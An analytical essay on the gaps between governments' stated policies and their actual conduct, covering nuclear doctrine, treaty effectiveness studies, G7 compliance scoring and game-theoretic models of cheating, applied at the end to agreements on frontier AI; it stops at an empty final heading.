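# Gaps between states' stated policies and their actual conduct, and what they mean for governing AI and other advanced technology

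## Stated policy, actual conduct and the kinds of gap between them

Declaratory policy is what a government publicly says it does, will do or will not do. Action policy is what it actually plans, funds, orders and does. The terms go back to Paul Nitze, who had directed the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff until 1953. In "Atoms, Strategy and Policy" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1956), he pointed out that people used the word "policy" to mean either statements a government makes for their political and psychological effect (the declaratory sense) or the guidelines that would really govern its behaviour in a crisis (the action sense).

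Nitze needed the distinction for an argument about nuclear threats. On January 12, 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would answer Communist aggression at a time and place of its own choosing, with any weapon it had, a threat that soon became known as "massive retaliation". Nitze was in the room, and *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of him, describes his objections. The United States had a practical monopoly of deliverable atomic bombs in June 1950, and Stalin still let North Korea invade the South. Nitze thought that nobody would believe a blanket nuclear threat against small attacks, and that it drew money away from the conventional forces that might deter them. In the terms of his later article, a government can gain something by making such a threat and still have strong reasons not to carry it out. He still thought that declarations and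 unused weapons could have an effect. The same article compares nuclear weapons to chess queens that "may never be brought into play" but still determine which side can safely advance a pawn.

The vocabulary has since proved useful well beyond nuclear weapons, including for the promises governments now make about artificial intelligence. Here, a gap is any difference between declaratory policy and action policy at a given time. It does not have to be illegal or intentional.

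### Four layers of policy

It helps to divide "action policy" into parts. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994), a history of US nuclear policy in the Cold War, divides nuclear strategy into declaratory policy, employment policy (which targets planners choose and how they intend to strike them), acquisition policy (which weapons the government develops and buys) and deployment policy (where the forces are and how ready they are). A version that fits other subjects has four layers: public words, internal orders and plans, budgets and equipment, and conduct.

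Njolstad warns against studying stated policy alone, and his own chronology supports this. He divides 1948 to 1991 into six successive strategies, from the "atomic blitz" to the "countervailing strategy", but concludes that the main goals, to deter war if possible and win it if necessary, stayed remarkably stable throughout.

An invented case shows how the layers can come apart. Suppose that a defence minister tells parliament: "A person will approve every strike."

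The minister has not said who will approve a strike or how far in advance they may do so, though the promise sounds complete as publicly worded.

The officers who turn the sentence into a standing order have to settle both points. They decide that a commander may approve an area for six hours at a time. They also exempt the guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because nobody could approve each shot fast enough. The order is classified, and the minister may never read the exemption.

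Then the procurement office buys drones. Each one sends pictures to an operator and waits for approval. Jamming can cut the radio link, so the manufacturer has added a mode in which the drone continues without the operator, using its last list of targets. The order forbids this mode, but the drones have it. The budget pays for one operator per twenty drones, a ratio that neither the minister nor the drafters of the order considered.

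Suppose three units fight a war for the same government under the same pledge. In the first, the enemy jams the link in the first week, and a commander who is losing drones switches on the forbidden mode. In the second, the link holds, but an operator with twenty screens approves every request within a few seconds and judges almost none of the strikes. In the third, a cautious commander requires two approvals for each target, which is more than the order demands.

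The layers do not always run from the top down, either, because a state can order weapons before it announces the strategy for using them. Njolstad notes that President Truman's last defence budget already favoured the bombers and hydrogen bombs on which massive retaliation would rest. He quotes another observer's view that Eisenhower needed only to supply a strategy that fitted the forces already on order.

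Massive retaliation also shows that three layers can agree while the fourth, conduct, remains in doubt. Njolstad judges that for the first three or four years Eisenhower's purchases and deployments fitted the doctrine well, and the war plans were as blunt as the speeches. Nitze doubted that a president would actually carry out the threat, and neither the plans nor the budget could have settled that question. In the spring of 1954, a few months after Dulles spoke, Eisenhower chose not to stave off the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. This single decision is weak evidence for Nitze's doubt, since Dulles had advertised a capacity to retaliate but had not promised to use it on every occasion.

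Outsiders can see some layers more clearly than others. Statements are public, orders are often secret, budgets are partly public, and satellites can photograph some equipment. When an internal document becomes public, it may be most useful as evidence for checking public claims. The Arms Control Association compared a US administration's claim that it was reducing the role of nuclear weapons with the military's updated nuclear doctrine. It found that modernised nuclear weapons would still be on high alert, and that conventional forces and missile defences would only complement them.

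Conduct is the hardest layer to observe when a promise concerns a crisis that may never come. For this reason, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, argued in Arms Control Wonk's *Declaratory Policy* (2010) that the United States should say why it has nuclear weapons and stop discussing when it would use them. Officials make decisions about forces and posture every day, and a statement of purpose has to fit those decisions now. The same approach could work for the drone pledge. An inspector could in principle check a promise to buy no drone that can attack without its radio link, but a promise never to switch that mode on would remain untested until fighting began.

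### How firmly different instruments bind

The minister in the example made the promise in a speech. The government could also have made it in a directive, a joint declaration with other states, a treaty or a law. These instruments differ in who can hold the government to its word and how hard it is for the government to withdraw. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Who can hold the government to it | How the government gets out |
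|---|---|---|
| Speech | Voters, allies and rivals, through criticism | Someone gives a different speech |
| National directive | Superiors, who can discipline officials | The leader or ministry issues a new one, sometimes in secret |
| Political declaration (a joint statement by states that is not legally binding) | The other states that joined, through protest | It stops acting on the declaration |
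| Treaty | The other parties, under international law, and inspectors if the treaty provides for them | It withdraws formally, usually after a period of notice |
| Domestic statute | Courts and the legislature | The legislature repeals or amends the law |

This ranking is approximate. A directive and a political declaration rank close together because a directive binds officials but isn't made to other governments, while a declaration is made publicly to other governments without binding anyone. A statute belongs at the top only where courts and legislators can check the executive in practice. In a one-party state, the leadership may find it easier to set aside its own law than a treaty whose other parties are watching.

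Even a speech can bind a state more than its formal status suggests. Arms Control Wonk (2009), discussing whether the United States should promise never to use nuclear weapons first, endorses the analyst Michael Gerson's view that such a promise gets its force from "audience costs", meaning that leaders commit themselves by making sure they would be humiliated if they broke their word. A pledge that a president repeats at every summit could therefore hold better than a declaration that nobody remembers.

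None of this measures an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. A treaty can be firmly binding and still not require a government to change what it does.

### Six kinds of gap

Gaps that look alike from outside can have quite different origins. Six kinds cover most cases:

- *Deceit.* A government makes a promise that it does not mean to keep, or conceals that it is breaking one. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly ran a large programme to make them.
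- *Later reversal.* A government means what it promises and afterwards changes its mind. India had pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2003 it reserved the right to answer chemical or biological attacks with them.
- *Bureaucratic drift.* Leaders announce a change and the agencies carry on much as before. US nuclear war plans changed less in the early 1960s than the new doctrine of "flexible response" suggested.
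- *Incapacity.* A government wants to keep its promise and lacks the means. A ministry orders human approval for every drone strike and cannot afford radios that withstand jamming.
- *Use of a loophole.* A government keeps to the letter of a promise and escapes its purpose. A commander approves a whole district for six hours and counts every strike inside it as approved.
- *Conduct stricter than the stated policy.* A government does less than it has reserved the right to do. The United States has long kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first, and has used none since 1945.

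The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes India's change of policy as abandoning no-first-use, and quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's remark that India was "copying the United States". But India announced the change, so its stated policy no longer included the promise it had withdrawn. The remaining gap was between the new policy and the old promise, which still matters to any state that had relied on that promise, even though nobody had lied to it.

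It is useful to tell these kinds of gap apart mainly because a remedy for one is often useless against another. Inspectors and penalties are the obvious answer to deceit, but they do little about incapacity, where the state needs money, equipment or time and a fine leaves it with less money. Drift calls for supervision inside the government to audit the units, rewrite the training and check that the budget matches the order. A loophole calls for better drafting. The other parties can prepare for a reversal by asking for a more binding commitment or a longer period of notice, which will not stop a determined government but gives them more time.

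Each kind of gap also supports a different forecast. A government that has deceived will probably do so again while its reasons last, so its new assurances deserve little trust. One that uses loopholes has shown that it cares about the letter of its commitments, so tighter wording may well change what it does. Gaps caused by incapacity should shrink as the state gets richer or better organised. Drift is almost no guide to the leaders' sincerity, and it can last for as long as nobody checks.

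Conduct stricter than policy differs from the other kinds of gap because most people would not want to close it by loosening the conduct. The natural remedy is to write the restraint down. *Containing the Atom*, an essay on Nitze and the habit of not using nuclear weapons, cites a warning against this from the strategist Thomas Schelling. He thought that codifying the habit would turn it into "lawyers' business", with disputes over wording. On that view, a written rule might create loopholes that the unwritten one never had. Without a written rule, though, other states have no promise to point to if the restraint ends.

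Comparing the four layers helps identify the kind of gap. If the secret order contradicts the speech, deceit or an unannounced reversal is likely. If the order matches the speech but the equipment cannot carry it out, it is more likely that the state lacks the capacity or that nobody told the procurement office about the policy. If words, orders and equipment all agree and the soldiers do something else, the problem lies in training, supervision or the pressure of battle. One kind of gap can also become another. Drift, for example, becomes deceit when leaders discover it, leave it uncorrected and keep repeating the pledge.

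Even good evidence of a gap between policy and conduct is easy to misread. The Soviet Union declared during the Cold War that it would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. Lewis's Arms Control Wonk post reproduces a newspaper report in which Charles Ferguson, a former State Department official, says that the archives later revealed scenarios in which Soviet leaders would have considered using nuclear weapons first. Those scenarios show a gap between words and plans, but they are weaker evidence of deceit, because armed forces plan for many things that their leaders do not intend. Lewis also describes an unofficial meeting in Beijing at which Americans asked what China would do if conventional weapons struck its nuclear forces. The question disturbed the Chinese participants, and the Americans concluded that China's no-first-use pledge was not very serious, although they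 had learned nothing about Chinese orders, weapons or conduct.

### Deliberate ambiguity

Sometimes a government declines to state a policy. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. In September 1948 a top-secret US memorandum, NSC-30, recommended that the armed forces plan for the use of atomic weapons, that the president alone decide whether to use them, and that nobody announce in advance what he was likely to decide. Njolstad recounts that Truman never specified the circumstances in which he would use them. The government was making more and more plans internally but said little publicly. One can object to this secrecy, but Truman's conduct could not break a promise about when he would use the bomb, because he had not made one.

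A workable test of whether a stated policy commits a state to anything is to ask what conduct would contradict it. A drone strike that no person approved would contradict "A person will approve every strike." "We will use autonomous weapons responsibly" is very hard to contradict, so it is closer to saying nothing. Lewis notes that a well-chosen phrase such as "last resort" can convey a sense of commitment without making one, which puts it near the border between these two kinds of statement.

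The argument for ambiguity is that unforeseen events can make a categorical promise hard to keep, so a government that stays silent avoids promising more than it can be sure of. Lewis cites the late British official Michael Quinlan, who said that his side did not expect to use nuclear weapons first and would do everything to avoid it, but could not guarantee it.

It also leaves the audience to guess what is meant. When President Bush said in April 2006 that "all options are on the table" over Iran, many people heard a nuclear threat, and the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, called the idea of a nuclear strike "completely nuts". Franklin (2010), a US Air Force officer, argues in his thesis, *Miscalculated Ambiguity*, that such misreadings are becoming more dangerous as more states acquire nuclear weapons. He also argues that competitors watch eagerly for "say-do" gaps. He wanted Washington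 to state plainly that its nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. His own case studies weaken the point somewhat, since he found little evidence that changes in US declarations much influenced competitors' nuclear decisions.

Some policies described as ambiguous are contradictory. Lewis called the US policy of the time "incoherent, not ambiguous", because it combined two statements that could not both hold. Washington had promised, with some exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against states that had renounced them by treaty. It also refused to rule out a nuclear reply to a chemical or biological attack, whoever made it. Any plan for responding to a chemical attack by one of those states would therefore depart from something the government had said.

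## How often governments keep their commitments

There is no general figure for how often governments keep their commitments, because no one has a complete list of them. Researchers have instead measured parts of the question. The largest study is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), which Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, led for ten years.

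### What treaties change

In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman writes that his team searched 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. The team then combined the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis. Countries have made more than 250,000 treaties, and most have never been evaluated this way.

The studies are hard to pool because they measure such different things. One might estimate how a treaty changed exports, and another how a treaty changed the use of torture. Poirier and Hoffman explain to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the team therefore converted every result into a Z-statistic. This is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose one study finds that a treaty raised exports by 2%, with a standard error of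 0.5 points, and another finds that a treaty cut torture by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points. The export result has a Z of 4 and the torture result a Z of 2, even though the change in exports is a tenth of the size, because the export estimate is more precise. A high pooled Z is therefore better evidence that treaties of some kind had an effect than of how large the effect was.

On this measure, only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects that governments intended. The team found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. For example, child labour fell in countries that joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) but rose in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for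 the diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences for ignoring the terms.

The team also compared four design features. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with better results, but complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. The team had planned a comparison by enforcement mechanism in its protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so the finding is less likely to be a fluke from trying many comparisons.

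Even so, Poirier and Hoffman go further than their data when they conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. States choose which treaties include enforcement, and they may accept penalties mostly when they already expect to comply. In that case, the enforcement clause did not cause the good result. A finding of "no measurable effect" is also ambiguous, because some of these treaties may have failed and others may lack good studies, as Poirier and Hoffman point out.

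An average over a whole policy area can hide one treaty that worked among several that did not. Policy areas also differ in how much a government controls the outcome. A finance ministry can cut a tariff overnight, and customs records will soon show what happened to imports, but a government that ratifies a children's rights treaty still has to find the workshops that employ children.

None of these figures measures compliance, meaning whether states did what the treaties required. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives an example of the difference. Members of the international whaling convention fully obeyed the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

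### How the G7 scores against its promises

The G7 Research Group, a volunteer project at the University of Toronto, has published compliance reports on the Group of Seven every year since 1996. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) contains the latest full set of marks, covering the year after the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada.

They picked 20 of the summit's 148 commitments and scored each of the eight members (seven countries and the European Union) on each one. Full compliance earns +1, partial compliance or work in progress earns 0, and failure or contrary action earns −1. They then convert the averages to percentages, with −1 as 0%, 0 as 50% and +1 as 100%.

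The overall average was +0.61, or 80%. Of the 160 individual marks, 106, or about two-thirds, were for full compliance, and the average is higher because each partial mark counts as 50%. The four previous summits scored between 90% and 96%, while *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 summit, puts the long-run average at 78%.

| Commitment | Full | Partial | None | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhance border management | 8 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
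| Sustain investment in AI programmes for small firms | 6 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 6 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Foster a common understanding of transnational repression | 4 | 1 | 3 | 56% |
| Develop a roadmap for standards-based minerals markets | 0 | 5 | 3 | 31% |
| All 20 commitments | 106 | 45 | 9 | 80% |

The two AI commitments required little of governments. In the first, G7 leaders promised to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized firms, including support for access to compute. They named no sum, and a government that was already funding such programmes could comply by continuing to do so. In the second, they promised to "adopt AI to help build secure, resilient, and affordable energy systems", but did not say how much AI, in which systems or by when.

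The follow-up was similar. ISED's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a page from Canada's industry department, records that members responded to part of the first plan by sharing "existing and planned" investments and initiatives. Leaders had also asked ministers for a work plan on AI and energy by the end of 2025, and the G7 (2025) produced one. Its items include "exploring best practices" for using AI to speed up regulatory review of energy projects.

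The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) counts a promise to continue past behaviour as a commitment, on the grounds that it limits a government's freedom to change course. This is reasonable, since a government looking for savings might otherwise have cut the programme. But it means that a government that changed its plans can receive the same mark as one that never considered changing them.

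Analysts mostly judge whether governments keep their commitments by counting actions. In 2024 G7 leaders promised to work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work. Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave full marks for four "strong actions", which could include funding research or leading a summit on AI and work. The members scored 94%, but the scoring did not measure whether work had become more equal. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen found that Canada fully complied with a 2025 pledge on skills for the quantum technology sector, and the first evidence they list is a grant of 656,053 Canadian dollars for women with episodic disabilities. As they describe it, the project has no particular connection with quantum technology.

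The minerals commitment was more specific. Leaders promised a roadmap that would "establish a set of criteria" as a minimum threshold for markets in critical minerals. The G7's *Roadmap to Promote Standards-based Markets for Critical Minerals* (2025) appeared that October, but it left the criteria for members to develop later with industry, unions and others. This is a likely reason for the low score, since anyone could see that the promised criteria were missing.

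Specific wording cannot explain all the differences, though. The pledge to foster a common understanding of transnational repression (governments' harassment of critics abroad) was vague, yet France, Germany and Italy received the lowest mark for it. Twenty commitments from one summit are also too few to separate the effect of wording from the effects of subject, cost or political interest.

*G7 France* gives trade pledges an average of 70%, below the G7's overall figure, whereas trade treaties did best in Hoffman's review. The two results do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. They suggest that governments do not reliably keep commitments just because they concern trade, and that the form of the commitment may matter.

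### The dispute over easy promises

A high compliance rate can mean that governments take their commitments seriously, or that they mainly commit to things they find easy. Political scientists and lawyers have argued about this since the 1990s.

Abram and Antonia Chayes argue that nobody can verify the general level of compliance with international agreements. They treat a tendency to comply as a useful assumption, though many people cite them for the view that most states comply with most of their agreements. They quote the lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law", and note that people repeat it without supplying evidence. It is also unclear how to count compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

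Chayes and Chayes give several reasons for their assumption. Officials have limited time, so they tend to follow an established rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages again. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests and need not join those that don't. Governments also feel some obligation to obey the law, and an act that breaks a treaty can provoke a stronger reaction than the same act would if no treaty prohibited it. If the Soviet Union had built a large missile defence system with no treaty against it, the United States would have responded militarily or politically, but building it in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have damaged every area of relations between the two countries.

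When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes mostly blame ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time that social and economic changes take. They accept that some violations are deliberate but think these are less common. Scholars call this the "managerial" view because its supporters treat non-compliance as a problem to manage through technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and more transparency.

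In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what follows from it. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras in her district have cut rehearsals by 75% and make no more mistakes than those in another district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect everyone to break.

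What the board member needs is a measure of difficulty, and for treaties Downs and colleagues propose depth, the amount of real change that an agreement demands. They expect deeper agreements to need stronger enforcement, and use a model of two states cutting tariffs to show why. Let *C* be a state's benefit per period when both keep the treaty, *D* its benefit in a period when it cheats and the other does not, and *N* its benefit when neither cooperates. If the other state responds to cheating by suspending cooperation for *T* periods, then cheating does not pay as long as

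*D* − *C* ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × (*C* − *N*)

where δ is the value a state places on the next period relative to the present one. The left side is the immediate gain from cheating, and the right side is the later loss. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95 and start both tariffs at 100%. Two periods of punishment are then enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get deeper.

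Downs and colleagues draw some of their evidence from arms control. The first US-Soviet strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second, in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues make a similar argument about the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They cite research suggesting that polluters were already prepared to make the cuts the treaty required, and note that most of the cuts came before ratification.

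Compliance was worse under a deeper treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923 and limited the size of warships. Two American aircraft carriers each displaced nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. Some terms, such as "naval base", were ambiguous, as the managerial view would predict. But a government knows how large a ship it is building, and neither ambiguity nor incapacity explains Japan's systematic cheating.

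The nuclear and conventional arms agreements at the end of the Cold War are evidence on the other side, because they required large cuts without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit this but doubt that the treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was collapsing. Their doubt is reasonable, but it also shows how flexible the idea of depth can be, since anyone who wants to explain away a successful deep treaty can argue that the state would have changed anyway.

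Hoffman's results give Downs and colleagues some support, since enforcement was associated with better outcomes and transparency and oversight were not, but they don't settle the matter, for the reasons already given. Shallow agreements may also have value, because, as Chayes and Chayes point out, a loose agreement may be the start of more serious work on a problem. But Downs and colleagues have the better argument about what a high score proves. The 88% for the two AI pledges shows that most G7 members did something on the subject, but it is very weak evidence that they would keep a promise to restrict AI systems they wanted to build.

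### Which states join

States choose which agreements to join as well as what to put in them, which creates a second selection problem. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the human rights records of 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified human rights treaties generally had better records than those that had not. After she accounted for other influences, however, ratification was often associated with worse practices than otherwise expected.

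Her explanation is that ratifying a treaty lets a government express support for human rights, and that other countries reward this without checking what the government does afterward. A government might even use ratification to relieve pressure for real change. But the correlation does not prove that treaties cause abuse. If governments with worsening records are more likely to ratify, their records will look worse afterward even if the treaty has no effect.

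Selection can also make a treaty look more effective than it is. Beth Simmons found that members of the International Monetary Fund that accepted a legal duty not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions were less likely to impose such restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that these countries already differed from other members, partly in ways that no dataset records. When she used a statistical model to allow for such hidden differences, she found that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

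Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They matched countries that had accepted the duty with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. Neither study is decisive, because matching accounts only for characteristics that researchers can observe, and von Stein's method depends on assumptions about those they cannot. If von Stein is right, the commitment could still help outsiders identify the countries that were likely to behave well anyway.

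The same problem affects one of Hoffman's more surprising findings, that treaties appeared to have larger effects when researchers measured from signing rather than from ratification or legal entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may itself change how governments behave, but governments may also sign when they have already begun to change.

### What a sound measurement needs

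A sound measurement starts with a baseline, a record of what the state was doing before it made the commitment. For the G7's promise to sustain AI investment, the baseline would be each member's spending on AI programmes for small firms in the year before the summit. Without that figure, an analyst who finds a new grant cannot tell whether total spending rose or fell.

Judging whether a commitment changed a state's conduct also requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what the state would have done without the commitment. This can differ from the baseline, which is what the state did before it made the commitment. If a government spent 100 million dollars on a programme before a summit and the same amount afterwards, its promise at the summit seems to have changed nothing. But if its finance ministry had planned to cut the programme to 60 million, the promise may have prevented a cut of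 40 million.

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* shows one way to estimate a counterfactual. The researchers already knew that many tobacco control policies work when countries carry them out, but they wanted to know whether adopting an international treaty had reduced smoking. They compared cigarette consumption after the treaty with what earlier trends would have predicted, and found no evidence that the treaty had sped up the global decline. Anything else that changed at about the same time can distort this kind of comparison. It helps to also compare against similar countries outside the agreement, though von Stein's work shows how hard it can be to find countries that are similar enough.

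Researchers can also ask people who would know. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examines a World Health Organization code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Four years after the code was adopted, most informants in four high-income countries reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result. Unlike spending figures, interviews like these can reveal why a policy changed, but informants may forget or have reasons to defend their government.

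Some of the evidence therefore has to come from outside the state being judged. The G7 Research Group is independent, but it works from public documents and media reports, and governments publicise their new programmes more eagerly than their cuts. Self-reporting causes similar problems within a government, for example when US agencies report on their own progress with AI mandates. Self-reporting is least reliable when a state has something to hide. In the naval case, anyone who relied on Japan's announced tonnage would have concluded that it was complying. To check the AI pledge, an analyst could ask small firms whether they had received any help and compare their answers with the programmes that ministries had announced.

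## Strategic reasons to promise one thing and do another

A government gets many of the benefits of a promise, such as praise at the signing, before anyone can tell whether it will follow through. The costs of keeping the promise may come years later, out of someone else's budget. A promise can therefore be worth making even if the government intends to break it or has hardly considered what keeping it would involve.

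### What a promise can buy

Scholars mention approval abroad more often than any other benefit. Simmons (2009) observes in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that governments publicise their ratifications of human rights treaties on websites for foreign readers, and that campaigning organisations praise them for ratifying. Groups at home that demanded a treaty may also reward the government, or at least stop criticising it for a while.

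A promise can change what other states do, too. A rival that believes the promise may hold back, which makes cheating more valuable. Japan's overweight cruiser, for example, was a bigger advantage while other navies kept roughly to the agreed limits. A promise can also delay punishment, because it is awkward to punish a government that has just agreed to stop. And it can get a state into the negotiations, where the state can influence the definitions and inspection rules whether or not it means to follow them.

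Simmons divides governments that ratify human rights treaties by motive. Sincere ratifiers value a treaty's contents and expect to comply. Strategic ratifiers want a benefit now and accept some risk of having to comply later. Strategic ratification is most tempting when outsiders know little about a government's conduct, or when its leaders care mainly about the near future.

She also describes "false negatives", governments that share a treaty's aims but do not ratify it. The United States, for example, protects women's rights fairly well in domestic law but has not ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women. Its common law system may be part of the reason, because independent judges in such systems can interpret a treaty in ways the government did not expect. Common law countries were about 66% less likely than others to ratify the covenant on economic, social and cultural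 rights in any given year. Not ratifying a treaty is therefore weak evidence of bad intentions.

Since nobody can observe motives directly, Simmons looks for signs of them in the timing of ratification. In countries that had never been democratic since the Second World War, leaders became more likely to ratify most of the treaties she studied the longer they had been in office. She found no such pattern in democracies. She argues that long-serving autocrats ratify because they can enjoy the praise and leave the consequences to the next government. But a leader who has held power for twenty years may instead feel secure enough to risk a treaty.

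Simmons's evidence on imitation is stronger. Governments often ratified when their neighbours did, and for most of the treaties this effect was greater before 1990 and in regions where states controlled the press. If neighbours had been persuading each other of the value of human rights, the effect should have been greatest where information flowed freely. Simmons concludes that many of these governments ratified to avoid standing out, because a country attracts more criticism when it is one of five that have not ratified than when it is one of fifty.

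Even so, she thinks most governments ratify because they support the treaty, and the rewards for insincerity may be smaller than people assume. Nielsen and Simmons, in *Rewards for Ratification*, found almost no evidence that countries received more aid, economic agreements or public praise after accepting four human rights commitments. In 1975, when the US Congress barred economic aid to governments with severe abuses, it commissioned reports on their conduct rather than relying on which treaties they had ratified. Nielsen and Simmons's results count against Hathaway's suggestion that other countries reward ratification. They are weaker evidence against the idea that governments ratify to avoid criticism, because data on praise would not show criticism that a government avoided.

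### Why anyone believes a promise

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use a hiring example to explain when such statements are worth believing. Sally knows her own ability, but the company does not, and it has one demanding job and one undemanding one. If Sally would not enjoy the demanding job unless she were able enough to do it, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the company learns nothing from her answer.

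A state that promises restraint usually wants its rival to believe it, whether it plans to keep its word or to cheat.

The more the two sides' interests overlap, the more precise their talk can be. In an intermediate case described by Farrell and Rabin, Sally wants to exaggerate her ability, but only slightly, because she does not want a job she cannot handle. The company could not trust a precise figure from her, but it could learn something from a rough answer, such as "high" or "low", if lying would mean exaggerating more than she wants to. Similarly, a vague diplomatic assurance may carry some information even though nobody would believe an exact one.

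Purely verbal threats can also be informative. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a state knows a threat may change how others see its intentions, and takes that risk only when it is sufficiently resolved. A promise of restraint seldom carries the same risk, since few rivals respond to one by arming themselves. On this reasoning, a rival should usually learn less from a purely verbal promise than from a purely verbal threat.

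A government can make its signals costly so that others will believe them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways to do this. Leaders *tie their hands* when they create audience costs, so that breaking their word would hurt them later. They *sink costs* when they spend money at the start, for example by mobilising troops, that they cannot recover whatever they do next. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. They do not bluff with either signal. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested these and two other methods in experiments and found that each could make a signal more credible when the costs were high.

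Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies Fearon's distinction between tying hands and sinking costs to membership of international bodies, which might either commit a government or signal what it wants. Both methods have a weakness when a government promises restraint. Tying hands works only if the audience finds out about cheating, so a government that cheats in secret may never be penalized. Sinking costs shows what a government wanted at the time, which may not be what it wants five years later.

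### How likely detection has to be

Suppose two states agree not to build a weapon. In each period, a state receives *R* if both keep the agreement, *T* if it secretly cheats while the other keeps it, and *P* if both cheat, where *T* > *R* > *P*. Each state values the next period at *d* times the present one, with *d* between 0 and 1. If a state cheats, the other detects it at the end of that period with probability *q*. Detection ends the agreement, and both states receive *P* in every later period.

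Cheating for one period brings an immediate gain of *T* − *R*. If the other state detects it, the cheat loses *R* − *P* in every later period, and that stream of losses is worth *d*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*) today. Since detection happens only with probability *q*, restraint pays when

*q* × *d*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T* − *R*

which rearranges to

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*) / [*d*(*R* − *P*)]

A state that has cheated without detection faces the same choice in the next period, so if it would not gain by cheating once, it would not gain by cheating repeatedly. The table shows how likely detection must be in each period to deter a patient state and a less patient one, with *R* set at 3 and *P* at 1.

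| Gain from secret cheating (*T*) | Detection needed if *d* = 0.9 | Detection needed if *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 1.22 (impossible) | 2.75 (impossible) |

When the temptation is small, even poor detection can deter cheating. If the chance of detection is 0.11 per period, a cheat goes undetected for about nine periods on average, but a patient state still gains nothing by cheating because the eventual loss is permanent. Once *T* passes 21, however, the patient state will cheat even if it is certain the other will catch it. The tariff model of Downs and colleagues has a similar limit, although in that model everyone sees the cheating and the question is how long the punishment must last.

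This is a problem for agreements about any technology that governments think will give them a decisive lead, as some may come to think of frontier AI. Better detection alone cannot save such an agreement, because the required probability of detection is above 1. The formula suggests other approaches.

One is to detect cheating sooner. The calculation assumes that a cheat enjoys a full period's gain before anyone can catch it. If the periods were a tenth as long, with payoffs and discounting scaled to match, even a bargain with *T* = 25 would need a chance of only about 0.12 in each short period. This works if the advantage builds up gradually, as it might if a state had to train a series of AI models, but not if it arrives all at once.

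Shared fear of a race can partly substitute for inspection. If both governments believed that an unrestrained race would be dangerous enough to make *P* equal to −5, the same temptation of 25 would require a detection probability of only about 0.31.

A state with a decisive lead, such as two years, may also stay ahead after its rival finds out and starts building, whereas in the model a cheat's payoff falls to *P* as soon as it is detected. If a cheat could expect 2.5 per period after detection instead of 1, deterring a temptation of only 5 would require a detection probability of 0.44 instead of 0.11. If it could expect 3 or more, detection would leave it no worse off than keeping its promise.

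### Where the model fails

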